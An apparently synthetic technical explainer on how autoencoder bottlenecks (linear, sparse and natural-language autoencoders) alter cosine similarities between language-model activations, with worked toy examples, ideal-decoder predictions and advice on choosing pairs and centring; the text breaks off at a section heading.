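# How autoencoder bottlenecks change the similarity between activation vectors, and how to read the change

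## Activations, bottlenecks and the similarity of pairs

An autoencoder is a neural network that copies its input through a restricted code. The encoder turns the input into the code, and the decoder rebuilds the input as closely as it can from the code alone. The code can hold less information than the input, so the copy is usually imperfect, and much of the interest is in what the copy leaves out.

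Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, use autoencoders to study language models. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a long list of numbers for every token position, called an activation vector, or activation for short. In most current models, this vector depends on the token and the text before it, so "bank" has different vectors after a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) used eight mid-sized models whose activations contain between 3,072 and 5,120 numbers. Nobody can read such a list directly. An autoencoder converts it into a form that is easier to inspect, then rebuilds the vector from that form. Comparing this reconstruction with the original is a check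 on how much information was kept.

An autoencoder encodes an activation into a code, then decodes the code into a reconstruction of the activation. To learn which differences between inputs it preserves, one can take many pairs of inputs and compare how similar their activations are with how similar their reconstructions are. If two inputs have clearly different activations but nearly identical reconstructions, the code has probably lost the information that distinguished them.

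### Three kinds of bottleneck

An autoencoder with no limit on its code can reconstruct its input perfectly without learning anything, because the encoder and decoder can both pass the vector along unchanged, as MIT's course chapter *Autoencoders* (2024) points out. The bottleneck is a limit on the code meant to prevent this. Three kinds of limit matter for activations.

A narrow bottleneck forces an activation of d numbers into a code of k numbers, with k much smaller than d. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) shows that if the encoder and decoder can only take weighted sums, and training minimises squared error, the best solution is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the k directions along which the data vary most. The encoder records how far an activation lies along each of them, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those k distances. Variation along the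 other d − k directions is lost, so two activations that differ only there come back identical. Non-linear networks can lose less, and in principle nothing. *Generative Models* notes that an encoder of unlimited power could give each of N data points its own serial number, which the decoder could use to look up the original. But this wouldn't work for activations outside the list, and real encoders constantly have to handle new ones. The loss in a non-linear network therefore has to be measured, because the width of the code isn't enough to deduce it.

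A sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits how many entries of the code can be active (nonzero) at once, though the code can be far longer than the activation. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained codes of up to 131,072 entries on a model whose activations have 512 numbers, with only 32 entries active by default. Each entry stands for one direction in a learned dictionary. The encoder computes a score for every entry, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining direction by its score, then sums the results and a fixed offset. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a learned threshold for each entry instead of a fixed count. Their dictionaries for the Qwen3 models have about 16,000 or 65,000 entries, with a target of 80 or 160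 active on average. With either method, a detail adds nothing of its own to the reconstruction if its entry scores even slightly below the cutoff or if the dictionary has no entry for it.

In a text bottleneck, the code is a piece of writing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models trained together to reconstruct activations. One model receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other produces a vector from the description alone. The description has to stay under 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits, while an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 65,500. Readable English carries far less than 8,300 bits, since most strings of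 tokens are gibberish. Activations do not use all of their capacity either, so this comparison does not prove that information is lost. Still, ordinary prose has no short way to give the exact values of thousands of numbers.

### Squared error, variance explained and cosine

Four toy activations of two numbers each are enough to show the measures at work:

A = (4, 1), B = (4, −1), C = (6, 1), D = (6, −1).

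In this example, the first number represents the general subject of an input and the second represents some detail. A narrow bottleneck keeps only the first number, and the decoder fills in the average, 0, for the second, so it reconstructs A as (4, 0).

Squared error is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. For A, it is (4 − 4)² + (1 − 0)² = 1. The other three also give 1, so the mean squared error is 1.

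Whether 1 is a lot depends on how spread out the activations were to begin with. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) supplies the scale. It compares the error with that of a lazy decoder which ignores the code and always returns the mean activation:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstructions ÷ mean squared error of always returning the mean).

The mean of the four toy activations is (5, 0). A's squared distance from the mean is (4 − 5)² + (1 − 0)² = 2, and the other three are equally far away, so FVE = 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, a decoder no better than one that always outputs the mean gives 0, and a worse one gives a negative value. Some papers, including the one by Lawson and colleagues, report the fraction *un*explained, which is 1 minus FVE.

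Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Two comparisons use the cosine, and confusing them leads to errors. Match similarity is the cosine between an activation and its own reconstruction. Pair similarity is the cosine between two different activations, or between their two reconstructions. In the toy case, A has a high match similarity of 0.97. But the autoencoder loses the detail that separates A from B and reconstructs both as (4, 0), so their pair similarity rises from 0.88 to exactly 1.

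### The part that all activations share

A and D differ in both numbers, but their cosine is 0.92. All six toy pairs have cosines above 0.88 because the four vectors point mostly along the first axis, where their mean lies.

Real activations often behave the same way. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three language models. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and Ethayarajh pictures it as a narrow cone containing all the vectors.

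Random pairs of activation vectors are similar in newer models too, but how similar varies a good deal. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports an average cosine between random pairs above 0.85 at mid-depth in every model tested, and as high as 0.99 in some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 families. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last activations of different prompts and reports an average of about 0.8 for a Pythia model but only about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral. The cosine also depends on how the vectors are collected. During debugging for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging over all the tokens of an input produced cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any two words, because one enormous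 activation near the start of the text dominated the average.

A raw cosine means little without the average cosine between unrelated inputs for comparison. In Ethayarajh's example, a pair with a cosine of 0.95 is unusually dissimilar if random pairs average 0.99, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that the two vectors are nearly identical.

The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the mean activation from every vector before computing cosines. In the toy case, A becomes (−1, 1), B becomes (−1, −1) and D becomes (1, −1). The cosine of A and B drops from 0.88 to 0, and that of A and D from 0.92 to −1. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, explain the effect by comparing the activations to stars in a distant galaxy. Seen from Earth, the stars all lie in almost the same direction, however far apart they are. Centring moves the observer to the middle of the galaxy.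 When they grouped the activations of a small Pythia model into clusters, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. Cluster centres are themselves averages, so 0.362 is not the average cosine between individual activations. Schiekiera and colleagues also subtract the mean over their 5,000 nouns before building any table of cosines.

You can check whether centring will matter much by dividing the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors, as *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) does. The ratio is near 0 when the vectors have little in common and near 1 when one shared direction dominates, as in the toy set, where it is 0.98.

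Inputs can still be distinguishable when their activations have high cosine similarity. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) extended each of 100 prompts with 1,000 different single tokens and recorded the smallest distance between the resulting activations at every layer. The activations were clearly separated even though they crowded into few directions. Small angles between activations can hold a lot of information, as long as nothing blurs them.

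### Two tables and the difference between them

Two tables hold the similarities before and after the autoencoder. In the first, S, the entry in row i and column j is the cosine between the activations of inputs i and j. The second, S′, has the same layout but uses the reconstructions. Both are symmetric with 1s on the diagonal, so n inputs give n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs to compare. For each pair, S′ − S is the change in similarity caused by encoding and decoding.

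Here are three short sentences:

1. The ferry to Oslo leaves at nine.
2. The ferry to Bergen leaves at noon.
3. Tomatoes need six hours of sun.

The cosines below are invented, and stand for centred vectors.

| Pair | S (before) | S′ (after) | S′ − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 | +0.17 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.11 | +0.03 |

The ferry and tomato sentences are as far apart as before, but the two ferry sentences are now almost identical. They differ only in the city and the hour, so the code may have lost those details. This is not yet certain, because even the best possible decoder raises some similarities (it returns an average wherever the code leaves the original uncertain), and a bad decoder can raise them for other reasons.

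Gupta, Banchs and Rosso (2014), in *Squeezing bottlenecks*, built this pair of tables for sentences from the Bible. They summarized the difference between the tables as the average squared difference between matching entries, and tracked it alongside the average match similarity. Squaring removes the sign, so their index doesn't show whether pairs moved closer together or further apart. Their inputs were also word counts, not activations. But they had a good reason to build the tables, because they considered reconstruction error a "poor measure" of whether the structure of the data survives.

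The toy activations show why, since two different bottlenecks both give an FVE of 0.5. One keeps only the first number, so it loses the detail and merges A with B and C with D. The other keeps only the second number, so it loses the subject and merges A with C and B with D.

The score can be much more misleading than that. Suppose a faulty decoder returns every toy activation exactly, but with 1 added to both numbers. The mean squared error is 2 and FVE is 0, yet every difference between inputs is intact. Now suppose instead that the first number varies by 10 on either side of its mean rather than by 1, and the bottleneck drops the second number as before. FVE is now 1 − 1/101, or 0.99, but the detail is still gone. An average reconstruction score measures how far vectors move, whereas telling two inputs apart depends on where their vectors lie relative to each other. A bottleneck can therefore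 remove a small difference between inputs while adding little error.

Reconstruction error and pair similarity can also respond very differently to the same change in trained networks. Gupta and colleagues trained one of their autoencoders roughly at first, then fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning cut its reconstruction error by 30 per cent, from 0.119 to 0.083, but cut the average squared change in pair similarity roughly 150-fold, from 0.726 to 0.005. In a second experiment, they narrowed the bottleneck of their other autoencoder step by step from 100 numbers to 10. Reconstruction error changed at an almost steady rate throughout and so didn't reveal a danger point, but the slope of the pair measure changed sharply at about 40 numbers.

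The nearest evidence for language-model activations is indirect. He et al. put their reconstructions back into the running Qwen3 model and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. Codes with more active entries generally worsened its predictions less, though the extra entries had only a limited effect on the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

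## What change to expect from an ideal decoder

Even the best possible decoder raises some similarities, because the averages it returns tend to lie closer together than the activations they replace. A measured rise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large a rise such a decoder would have caused. The FVE and the mean similarity of pairs before encoding are enough to estimate this. The numbers below are calculated, not measured, unless a source is named.

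### Why the best reconstruction is an average

Take all the activations that share one code, and call their average a. For any candidate reconstruction r,

average squared distance to r = average squared distance to a + |r − a|²,

where |r − a| is the distance between r and a. The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on r, so the error is smallest when r = a. In the earlier toy set, A = (4, 1) and B = (4, −1) share the code 4. Returning their average, (4, 0), gives a mean squared error of 1. Returning (4, 0.5) gives 1.25, which is the same 1 plus the squared distance of 0.25 between the two candidates.

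An ideal decoder returns this average for each code. Tarpey and Flury (1996), in *Self-Consistency*, show that no other function of the code has a lower mean squared error. This holds for any encoder, however bad. If an encoder gives every input the same code, the ideal decoder always returns the overall mean and scores an FVE of 0.

The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encode activations as text descriptions, which they sample at random. One activation can produce many texts, and one text can come from many activations. The ideal decoder averages the activations that could have produced the text, giving more weight to those more likely to produce it. *On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding* (2013) derives the same rule for codes that pick up noise on the way to the decoder.

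### Distances shrink by the fraction of variance explained

The variance of a set of activations is their average squared distance from the overall mean. If activations that share a code are grouped together, the law of total variance splits this variance into the spread of the group averages around the overall mean plus the scatter of activations around their own group's average.

With an ideal decoder, the group averages are the reconstructions, and the scatter within groups is the mean squared error. Therefore

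variance of reconstructions = variance of activations − mean squared error = FVE × variance of activations.

Tarpey and Flury prove the first equality, and also that the reconstructions have the same overall mean as the originals.

For two inputs drawn independently, the mean squared distance between their vectors is twice the variance, both before and after encoding, so encoding multiplies it by exactly the FVE. At an FVE of 0.7, the mean squared distance falls to 70 per cent of its original value, and the root-mean-square distance falls by about 16 per cent (√0.7 ≈ 0.84). The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8, which would correspond to falls in root-mean-square distance of 23 to 11 per cent.

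The rule holds for the toy set, where the FVE is 0.5 and the average squared distance over the six pairs falls from 5.33 to 2.67. But the rule only determines the average, and individual pairs change by different amounts. The squared distance between A and B falls from 4 to 0, the one between A and C stays at 4, and the one between A and D falls from 8 to 4.

The shrinkage rule can hold even for a decoder that falls short of the ideal. Mao, Gray and Linder (2010), in *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources*, prove the same variance equation for nearly optimal compression of a stream of single numbers, without using group averages. Their proof relies only on the fact that a code isn't optimal if multiplying all its outputs by one constant and adding another would reduce the error. Applied to vectors, the argument means that the rule holds for any decoder whose error can't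 be reduced by scaling all its outputs by the same factor and shifting them by the same vector.

The rule fails when the outputs are uniformly too close to the mean. Some sparse autoencoders have this fault, known as coefficient shrinkage.

The FVE also has to come from the same population as the pairs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) calculated the variance once, from the original model's activations on neutral prompts, and reused it for every finetuned version of the model. This makes scores comparable across versions, but a finetuned model's score on specialised prompts isn't the fraction of those prompts' own variance that is explained. The shrinkage factor for pairs of such prompts could therefore be quite different from the score.

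### Raw cosines rise when activations share a common part

Cosines need one more step because they depend on the vectors' lengths as well as the distances between them. Suppose every activation has length 1, and let m be the average cosine between independent pairs. The cosine of two length-1 vectors is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The average dot product of two independent activations equals the squared length of the mean activation, so that squared length is m. The variance is the average squared length of the activations minus the squared length of their mean, which is 1 − m.

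An ideal decoder leaves the mean where it was. The average product of two independent reconstructions is therefore still m. But the reconstructions are shorter than the activations, because the decoder has averaged away some of their variance. Their average squared length is

c² = m + FVE × (1 − m).

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If all the reconstructions have a length close to c, the mean pair similarity rises from m to about m/c². With m = 0.40 and an FVE of 0.7, c² is 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.82, so the mean similarity rises by 0.09 to 0.40/0.82 = 0.49, even though the paired inputs may be unrelated.

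| Mean pair similarity before | After, FVE 0.6 | After, FVE 0.7 | After, FVE 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The expected rise also shrinks as FVE increases during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the FVE of their NLA for Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71 during reinforcement learning. If m were 0.40 for that model, an ideal decoder would give unrelated pairs an average similarity of 0.64 at the first score and 0.48 at the second.

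For an ideal decoder whose reconstructions all have length c, c is also the match similarity. The activations that share a code average to their reconstruction, so the average dot product of an activation with its reconstruction is c². Dividing by their lengths, 1 and c, gives c. The rule can therefore be applied using the match similarity. For example, if the match similarity is 0.91 and the mean pair similarity is 0.40 before encoding, the mean pair similarity afterward should be about 0.40/0.91² = 0.48.

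Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that activation lengths vary considerably across models, token positions and finetuned versions. They follow the original NLA work in rescaling every vector to a fixed length, so the assumption of equal lengths holds for the activations. They also rescale the reconstructions, so the squared error, with lengths set to 1, becomes 2 × (1 − match similarity). Under this error, the best decoder's output points in the same direction as the group average and differs from it only in length. Cosines don't depend on length, so the m/c² rule still holds, with c as the match similarity.

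The shrinkage rule no longer holds after rescaling, because rescaling moves the reconstructions farther apart again. In the example with c² = 0.82, typical distances fall by about 8 per cent with rescaling, compared with 16 per cent without it.

Without rescaling, the lengths of the reconstructions can be very uneven, since a vague code gives a shorter vector than a precise one. A few very vague codes can lift the average similarity well above the m/c² prediction, even with an ideal decoder. In an extreme case, suppose m is 0.40 and the autoencoder reconstructs a random half of the inputs perfectly but gives the other half a single shared code. For the second half, the ideal decoder returns the overall mean, so the FVE is 0.5 and the m/c² rule predicts an average similarity of 0.57. The average cosine is actually 0.40 between two perfect reconstructions, 0.63 between a perfect one and a vague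 one, and exactly 1 between two vague ones. Weighting these by how often they occur gives 0.67.

A decoder whose outputs are too close to the mean causes a similar gap. If an ideal decoder with an FVE of 0.7 has all its deviations from the mean cut by a fifth, its FVE drops only to 0.67. For m = 0.40, the rule then predicts a mean similarity of 0.50, but the true value is 0.60. Subtracting the mean from the reconstructions before computing cosines removes this gap, because cutting every deviation by the same proportion doesn't change its direction.

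### A common part, a topic and a detail

Averages over random pairs can't reveal what kind of information a bottleneck drops. For that, one has to compare pairs that are related in known ways. Suppose each activation has length 1 and is the sum of three vectors at right angles to each other:

- a common part, identical for all inputs, with squared length 0.40;
- a topic, such as ferry timetables, with squared length 0.36;
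- a detail, such as the city of Oslo, with squared length 0.24.

Different topics are at right angles to each other, and so are different details. Both are numerous enough to average close to zero, so the mean activation is approximately the common part.

The dot product of two activations is then the sum of the squared lengths of the parts they share. Two unrelated inputs share only the common part, so their cosine is 0.40. Inputs about ferries to Oslo and ferries to Bergen also share the topic, so their cosine is 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76. Inputs about ferries to Oslo and museums in Oslo share the common part and the detail, so their cosine is 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64.

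If the bottleneck keeps the topic and drops the detail, a sentence about a ferry gets the same code whichever city the ferry goes to, so the ideal decoder outputs the average over the cities. The details cancel, which leaves only the common part and the topic in each reconstruction. Its squared length is 0.76, so the cosine between two reconstructions is their dot product divided by 0.76. The cosine becomes 0.40/0.76 = 0.53 for the unrelated pair and 0.76/0.76 = 1 for the two ferry sentences. The two Oslo sentences now share only the common part, so their cosine is also 0.53.

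Centring removes the common part from both the activations and the reconstructions, leaving squared lengths of 0.60 and 0.36. The similarity between the two ferry sentences then rises from 0.36/0.60 = 0.60 to 1, while the similarity between the two Oslo sentences falls from 0.24/0.60 = 0.40 to 0.

| Pair | Raw, before | Raw, after | Centred, before | Centred, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
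| Same topic, different detail | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Same detail, different topic | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0 |

The rise in similarity for unrelated pairs comes entirely from the common part, which makes up 40 per cent of the squared length of each activation but 53 per cent of that of each reconstruction, because the reconstruction leaves out the detail. It keeps all the topic information that distinguishes the two inputs, and the rise disappears after centring. With an FVE of 0.36/0.60 = 0.60, the m/c² rule also gives 0.53.

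The other two rows show the loss. Similarity rises for inputs that differed only in the detail, which have become identical, and falls for inputs that shared only the detail, which have become unrelated. Someone who looks only for rising similarities would miss the second effect. Averaging the two rows would also hide much of the damage, because the raw average rises only from 0.70 to 0.76, less than the harmless rise for unrelated pairs.

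The FVE depends on which inputs we count. Over all inputs, it is 0.60. Over ferry sentences alone, it is 0, because the only variance is in the detail and the autoencoder reproduces none of it.

Centring doesn't remove every harmless rise, though. Suppose the bottleneck keeps the topic and the country but not the city, and each country has two equally likely cities. For a ferry to Oslo, the ideal decoder returns the topic plus the average of the Oslo and Bergen details. Because those details are at right angles, averaging them halves the squared length of the detail part, from 0.24 to 0.12. Oslo and Bergen are now indistinguishable, with a cosine of 1. Ferries to Oslo and ferries to Naples are still easy to tell apart, yet their raw similarity has risen from 0.76 to 0.86 and their centred similarity from 0.60 to 0.75. Both rise because averaging shrinks the detail part, so the shared topic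 makes up more of each vector. A rise that stops short of 1 therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder confuses that pair.

### Linear autoencoders drop the directions of least variance

In the example, the choice of what to drop was arbitrary. For an autoencoder that can only take weighted sums, squared error determines what it drops, and that choice is simple enough to work out by hand.

When the activations are centred and the code is a single number, the encoder records how far an activation x extends along some direction w of length 1, which is x·w, and the decoder outputs (x·w)w. By Pythagoras, the squared error is |x|² − (x·w)². Only the second term depends on w, so the average error is lowest when w is the direction along which the activations vary most. Yu and Príncipe (2018), in *Understanding Autoencoders with Information Theoretic Concepts*, use this one-number case to show why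 a linear autoencoder is equivalent to PCA. With k numbers, the mean squared error is the sum of the variances along the directions the code leaves out. *σ-PCA* (2023) credits the result to papers by Bourlard and Kamp in 1988 and Baldi and Hornik in 1989, among others.

*From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) explains that if the decoder can add a fixed offset, the best offset accounts for the mean completely, and the code only has to describe deviations from it. The mean then survives even the narrowest bottleneck, which is why unrelated pairs become more similar. Without an offset, a network whose activations all point in roughly the same direction would use its first code number to represent that direction.

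The individual numbers in a linear autoencoder's code are harder to interpret than those of PCA, because the autoencoder learns the space that the top principal directions span but not the directions themselves (Kunin, 2019, *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*). Two trained networks can therefore have different codes but identical reconstructions. Pair similarities are then the same for both networks when computed from the reconstructions, but may differ when computed from the codes.

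A linear autoencoder at its optimum obeys the shrinkage rule because dropping directions splits the variance into a kept part and a lost part. But its decoder is not always ideal. Tarpey and Flury give the example of points spread evenly over the upper half of a disc. If the code records only a point's horizontal position, PCA reconstructs every point at the same average height. A better decoder would return a greater height near the middle, where the half-disc is tall, than near the edges. The linear decoder is ideal for some symmetrical distributions, including the normal distribution, but for other data a non-linear decoder could recover more from the same code.

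PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and the total variance of topics or details can be a poor guide to which directions those are. If the earlier example, with topics at 0.36 and details at 0.24, had 1,000 equally common topics but only 100 equally common details, each topic direction would have a variance of about 0.00036 and each detail direction about 0.0024. A linear bottleneck with room for 100 directions would then keep nearly all of the detail and drop the topics, even though topics account for more of the variance overall. Compression therefore doesn't always keep the gist and lose the detail, because the result depends on how the model arranges the two in its activations.

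A property can also be important but account for little variance, because it moves the vectors only slightly or changes in only a few inputs. Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), in *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where 5 of the 3,072 principal directions hold 90 per cent of the variance. They trained neural networks on the pictures after removing all but one band of directions. A network given only the lowest-variance band still classified 20 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

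The directions of highest variance were still the most useful for classification, and Ramesh and colleagues estimate that most of the information in the other bands was redundant or useful only in combination. A bottleneck that dropped those bands might reduce a classifier's accuracy on these images only slightly. The risk is greatest when a property appears only in a low-variance direction. The study used images rather than activations, so it shows only that useful information can lie in directions PCA would discard first.

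*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) analyses constructed data in which two hidden factors shape each vector. The first adds variance along its direction, so PCA finds it. PCA misses the second because the data are scaled so that its direction has no more variance than the surrounding noise. The factors are uncorrelated but dependent: the second might, for instance, tend to be large whenever the first is far from zero, whether positive or negative. Conde Mendes and colleagues proved that a linear autoencoder learns nothing about the second direction. A non-linear one with a single code unit can pick up both, given a suitable activation function (the non-linear step inside the unit). Yet the linear network has the lower reconstruction error on new data, so choosing between the two by FVE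 would favour the linear network even though it misses the second factor.

### Random error lowers similarity

An ideal decoder always gives the same output for the same code, and so does PCA. *Output-Constrained Lossy Source Coding With Application to Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2024) describes compression schemes whose decoders instead draw their output partly at random, so that the outputs follow a required distribution. A badly trained decoder can also produce errors that behave like random ones, varying from input to input in ways unrelated to the code's contents.

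Suppose a decoder adds an independent random vector, with mean zero and squared length e², to each ideal reconstruction. The random vectors of two inputs are unrelated, so on average they don't change the dot product of the two reconstructions, but they do make each reconstruction longer. The mean similarity of unrelated pairs therefore falls from the ideal decoder's m/c² to m/(c² + e²). It is below the original m when e² is greater than 1 − c², the variance that the code lost.

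In the example with the dropped detail, 1 − c² is 0.24. If e² is 0.36, the similarity of unrelated pairs falls from 0.40 before encoding to 0.36 after it, that of same-topic pairs falls from 0.76 to 0.68, and the FVE is 0. So random error has to be severe before raw similarities drop below their starting values. A smaller amount only cancels part of the expected rise.

The cancellation can be exact if the decoder receives the topic and picks a city at random instead of averaging over the cities. Every reconstruction then looks like a genuine activation, with a squared length of 1. Unrelated pairs stay at 0.40 and same-topic pairs at 0.76, as before encoding, although the code holds no information about the city. The loss shows only in the pairs that shared a detail, which fall from 0.64 to 0.40, and in the FVE, which is 0.20 instead of the averaging decoder's 0.60 because a wrong city causes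 twice the squared error of no city. Two ferry sentences may therefore have lost their destinations even if they keep their original similarity, and finding out takes further tests, such as decoding the same code twice.

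## Measuring the change: pairs, measures and controls

Comparing similarities before and after encoding can reveal only the losses that the inputs test for, so this section starts with how to choose texts, token positions and pairs. It then covers the cosines, followed by the summaries and controls needed to interpret them. Numbers without a cited source are calculations or invented examples.

### Choosing the activations

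The activations should come from texts not used to train the autoencoder, and from the layer it was trained on. The blog post *exploring generalization in nla s* tested an NLA trained on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B on all 28 layers. At layers 0, 1 and 27, the reconstructions were not significantly better than ones made from a description of a different text. A pair comparison at those layers would mostly measure the mismatch between the encoder and the layer.

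The texts should also resemble the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs on activations from contexts longer than 500 tokens, so a short sentence on its own is an unusual input for them. Putting every test sentence at the end of the same long passage would help, but it would also make all the activations more similar, so centring would matter more.

Token positions need the same care. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that tokens at the very start of an input had an average pairwise cosine above 0.99 in most layers of GPT-2, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) leaves out the first 16 positions of every document for a related reason.

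Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that positions before the user's prompt have identical activations whatever the prompt is, because an activation doesn't depend on later text. Similarly, two sentences that differ only in their last word have identical activations at every earlier position, so a cosine of 1 there is not evidence about the bottleneck. A good place to read the activation is a token that comes after the difference and is the same in both sentences, such as the final full stop.

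### Choosing the pairs before computing any similarities

Suppose one input is "The ferry to Oslo leaves pier four at nine and costs 60 euros." It can be part of several kinds of pair:

- **Random:** a sentence from an unrelated document, such as "Tomatoes need six hours of sun."
- **Same topic, different details:** "The ferry to Bergen leaves pier two at noon and costs 45 euros."
- **Same details, different topic:** "The lecture in Oslo starts in room four at nine and costs 60 euros."
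- **Minimal:** the original sentence with one fact changed, such as "ten" for "nine".

Random pairs give m, the average cosine used in the ideal-decoder rule. The Bergen pair tests the details together, and the lecture pair can show similarity falling when a bottleneck drops what two inputs share. Only minimal pairs isolate a single fact, and each fact needs its own set of pairs because a bottleneck could keep the city but lose the hour.

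The two inputs in a minimal pair must differ only in the property being tested. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited NLA descriptions by having language models change one claim at a time. One model made valid edits 68.4 per cent of the time and another 99.3 per cent. Most of the invalid edits also rewrote surrounding text, which inflated the apparent effect of a claim about sevenfold. These were edits to descriptions, but oversized edits to inputs would also mislead. If changing the hour also changes the phrasing, the reconstructions may remain different because of the phrasing even though the code has lost the hour.

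It helps to build the set in families, each with one base sentence and its partners, and to finalize the set before looking at any cosines. Random pairs should combine sentences from different families and different source documents.

### Raw cosines, centred cosines and dominant coordinates

The tables S and S′ are best computed twice, once from the raw vectors and once after centring. Lawson and colleagues, for example, used centring when measuring how much a token's activation changes from one layer to the next. They subtracted each layer's dataset mean before computing cosines because activations grow longer through the network.

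If the method rescales activations to a fixed length, as NLAs do, rescaling should come before centring. This order also stops a few very long vectors from dominating the mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such vectors in Gemma-3-27B.

The mean should come from the same kind of text as the pairs. Tuomi estimated the mean activation of the model Phi-2 on ordinary prose and compared its direction with that of the mean for other inputs. The cosine was 0.97 to 0.98 for new prose but 0.76 to 0.84 for code. Suppose, for example, that activations have length 1, m is 0.40 for both prose and code, and the two means have a cosine of 0.80. The squared distance between the means is then 2 × 0.40 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.16. Subtracting the prose mean from code activations leaves the difference between the means in every vector, so unrelated pieces of code have an average cosine of 0.16/(0.60 + 0.16)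 = 0.21 instead of 0.

It helps to subtract the mean activation from the reconstructions too, and then check whether the reconstructions' own mean matches it. With an ideal decoder, the two means are equal. If they differ, the decoder is making a constant error, which adds to 1 − FVE the squared distance between the means divided by the variance of the activations. This accounts for all of 1 − FVE in the earlier example of a faulty decoder that added 1 to both toy numbers. Centring the reconstructions on their own mean then shows whether the differences between inputs survived.

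Raw cosines are still worth reporting, because the model may use the part that centring removes. Tuomi removed the component along the mean direction from Phi-2's activations at layer 10. Roughly nine times as many units in that layer's feed-forward block then fired strongly, and the model's next-token predictions changed over 20 times as much as when Tuomi removed an equally large amount along a random direction. A decoder that reconstructs this component badly could therefore do damage that doesn't show up in centred cosines.

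Sometimes a handful of coordinates determines almost the whole cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine of two vectors u and v into one contribution per coordinate:

contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|).

The cosine of two activation vectors is the sum of the contributions from each coordinate. Averaging these contributions over random pairs shows which coordinates produce the high similarity between unrelated inputs. In two layers of the language model XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates supplied more than 99 per cent of this similarity.

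A coordinate with a large but constant value does limited harm, because it raises every cosine and centring removes it. A large coordinate that varies is worse, because it can determine which pairs look similar. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the one to five coordinates that contributed most on average, recomputed the cosines, and correlated them with the originals. In layer 11 of BERT, after they deleted one coordinate, the new cosines explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the old ones. In the earliest layers of most of the models they tested, deletion made almost no difference.

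Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also had very high variance. Standardisation, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, most consistently improved the match between cosines and human ratings of word similarity.

These models are older, but some newer ones have the same problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found single activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two directions held 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers.

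Standardisation should use the standard deviations of the activations for both the activations and the reconstructions. Dividing the reconstructions by their own standard deviations would scale a coordinate that the bottleneck had nearly erased back up to unit variance. The ideal-decoder predictions still apply, because rescaling a coordinate by a constant rescales its average within each code by the same constant. But m, c and FVE have to be recomputed from the standardised vectors.

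### Plotting similarity after against similarity before

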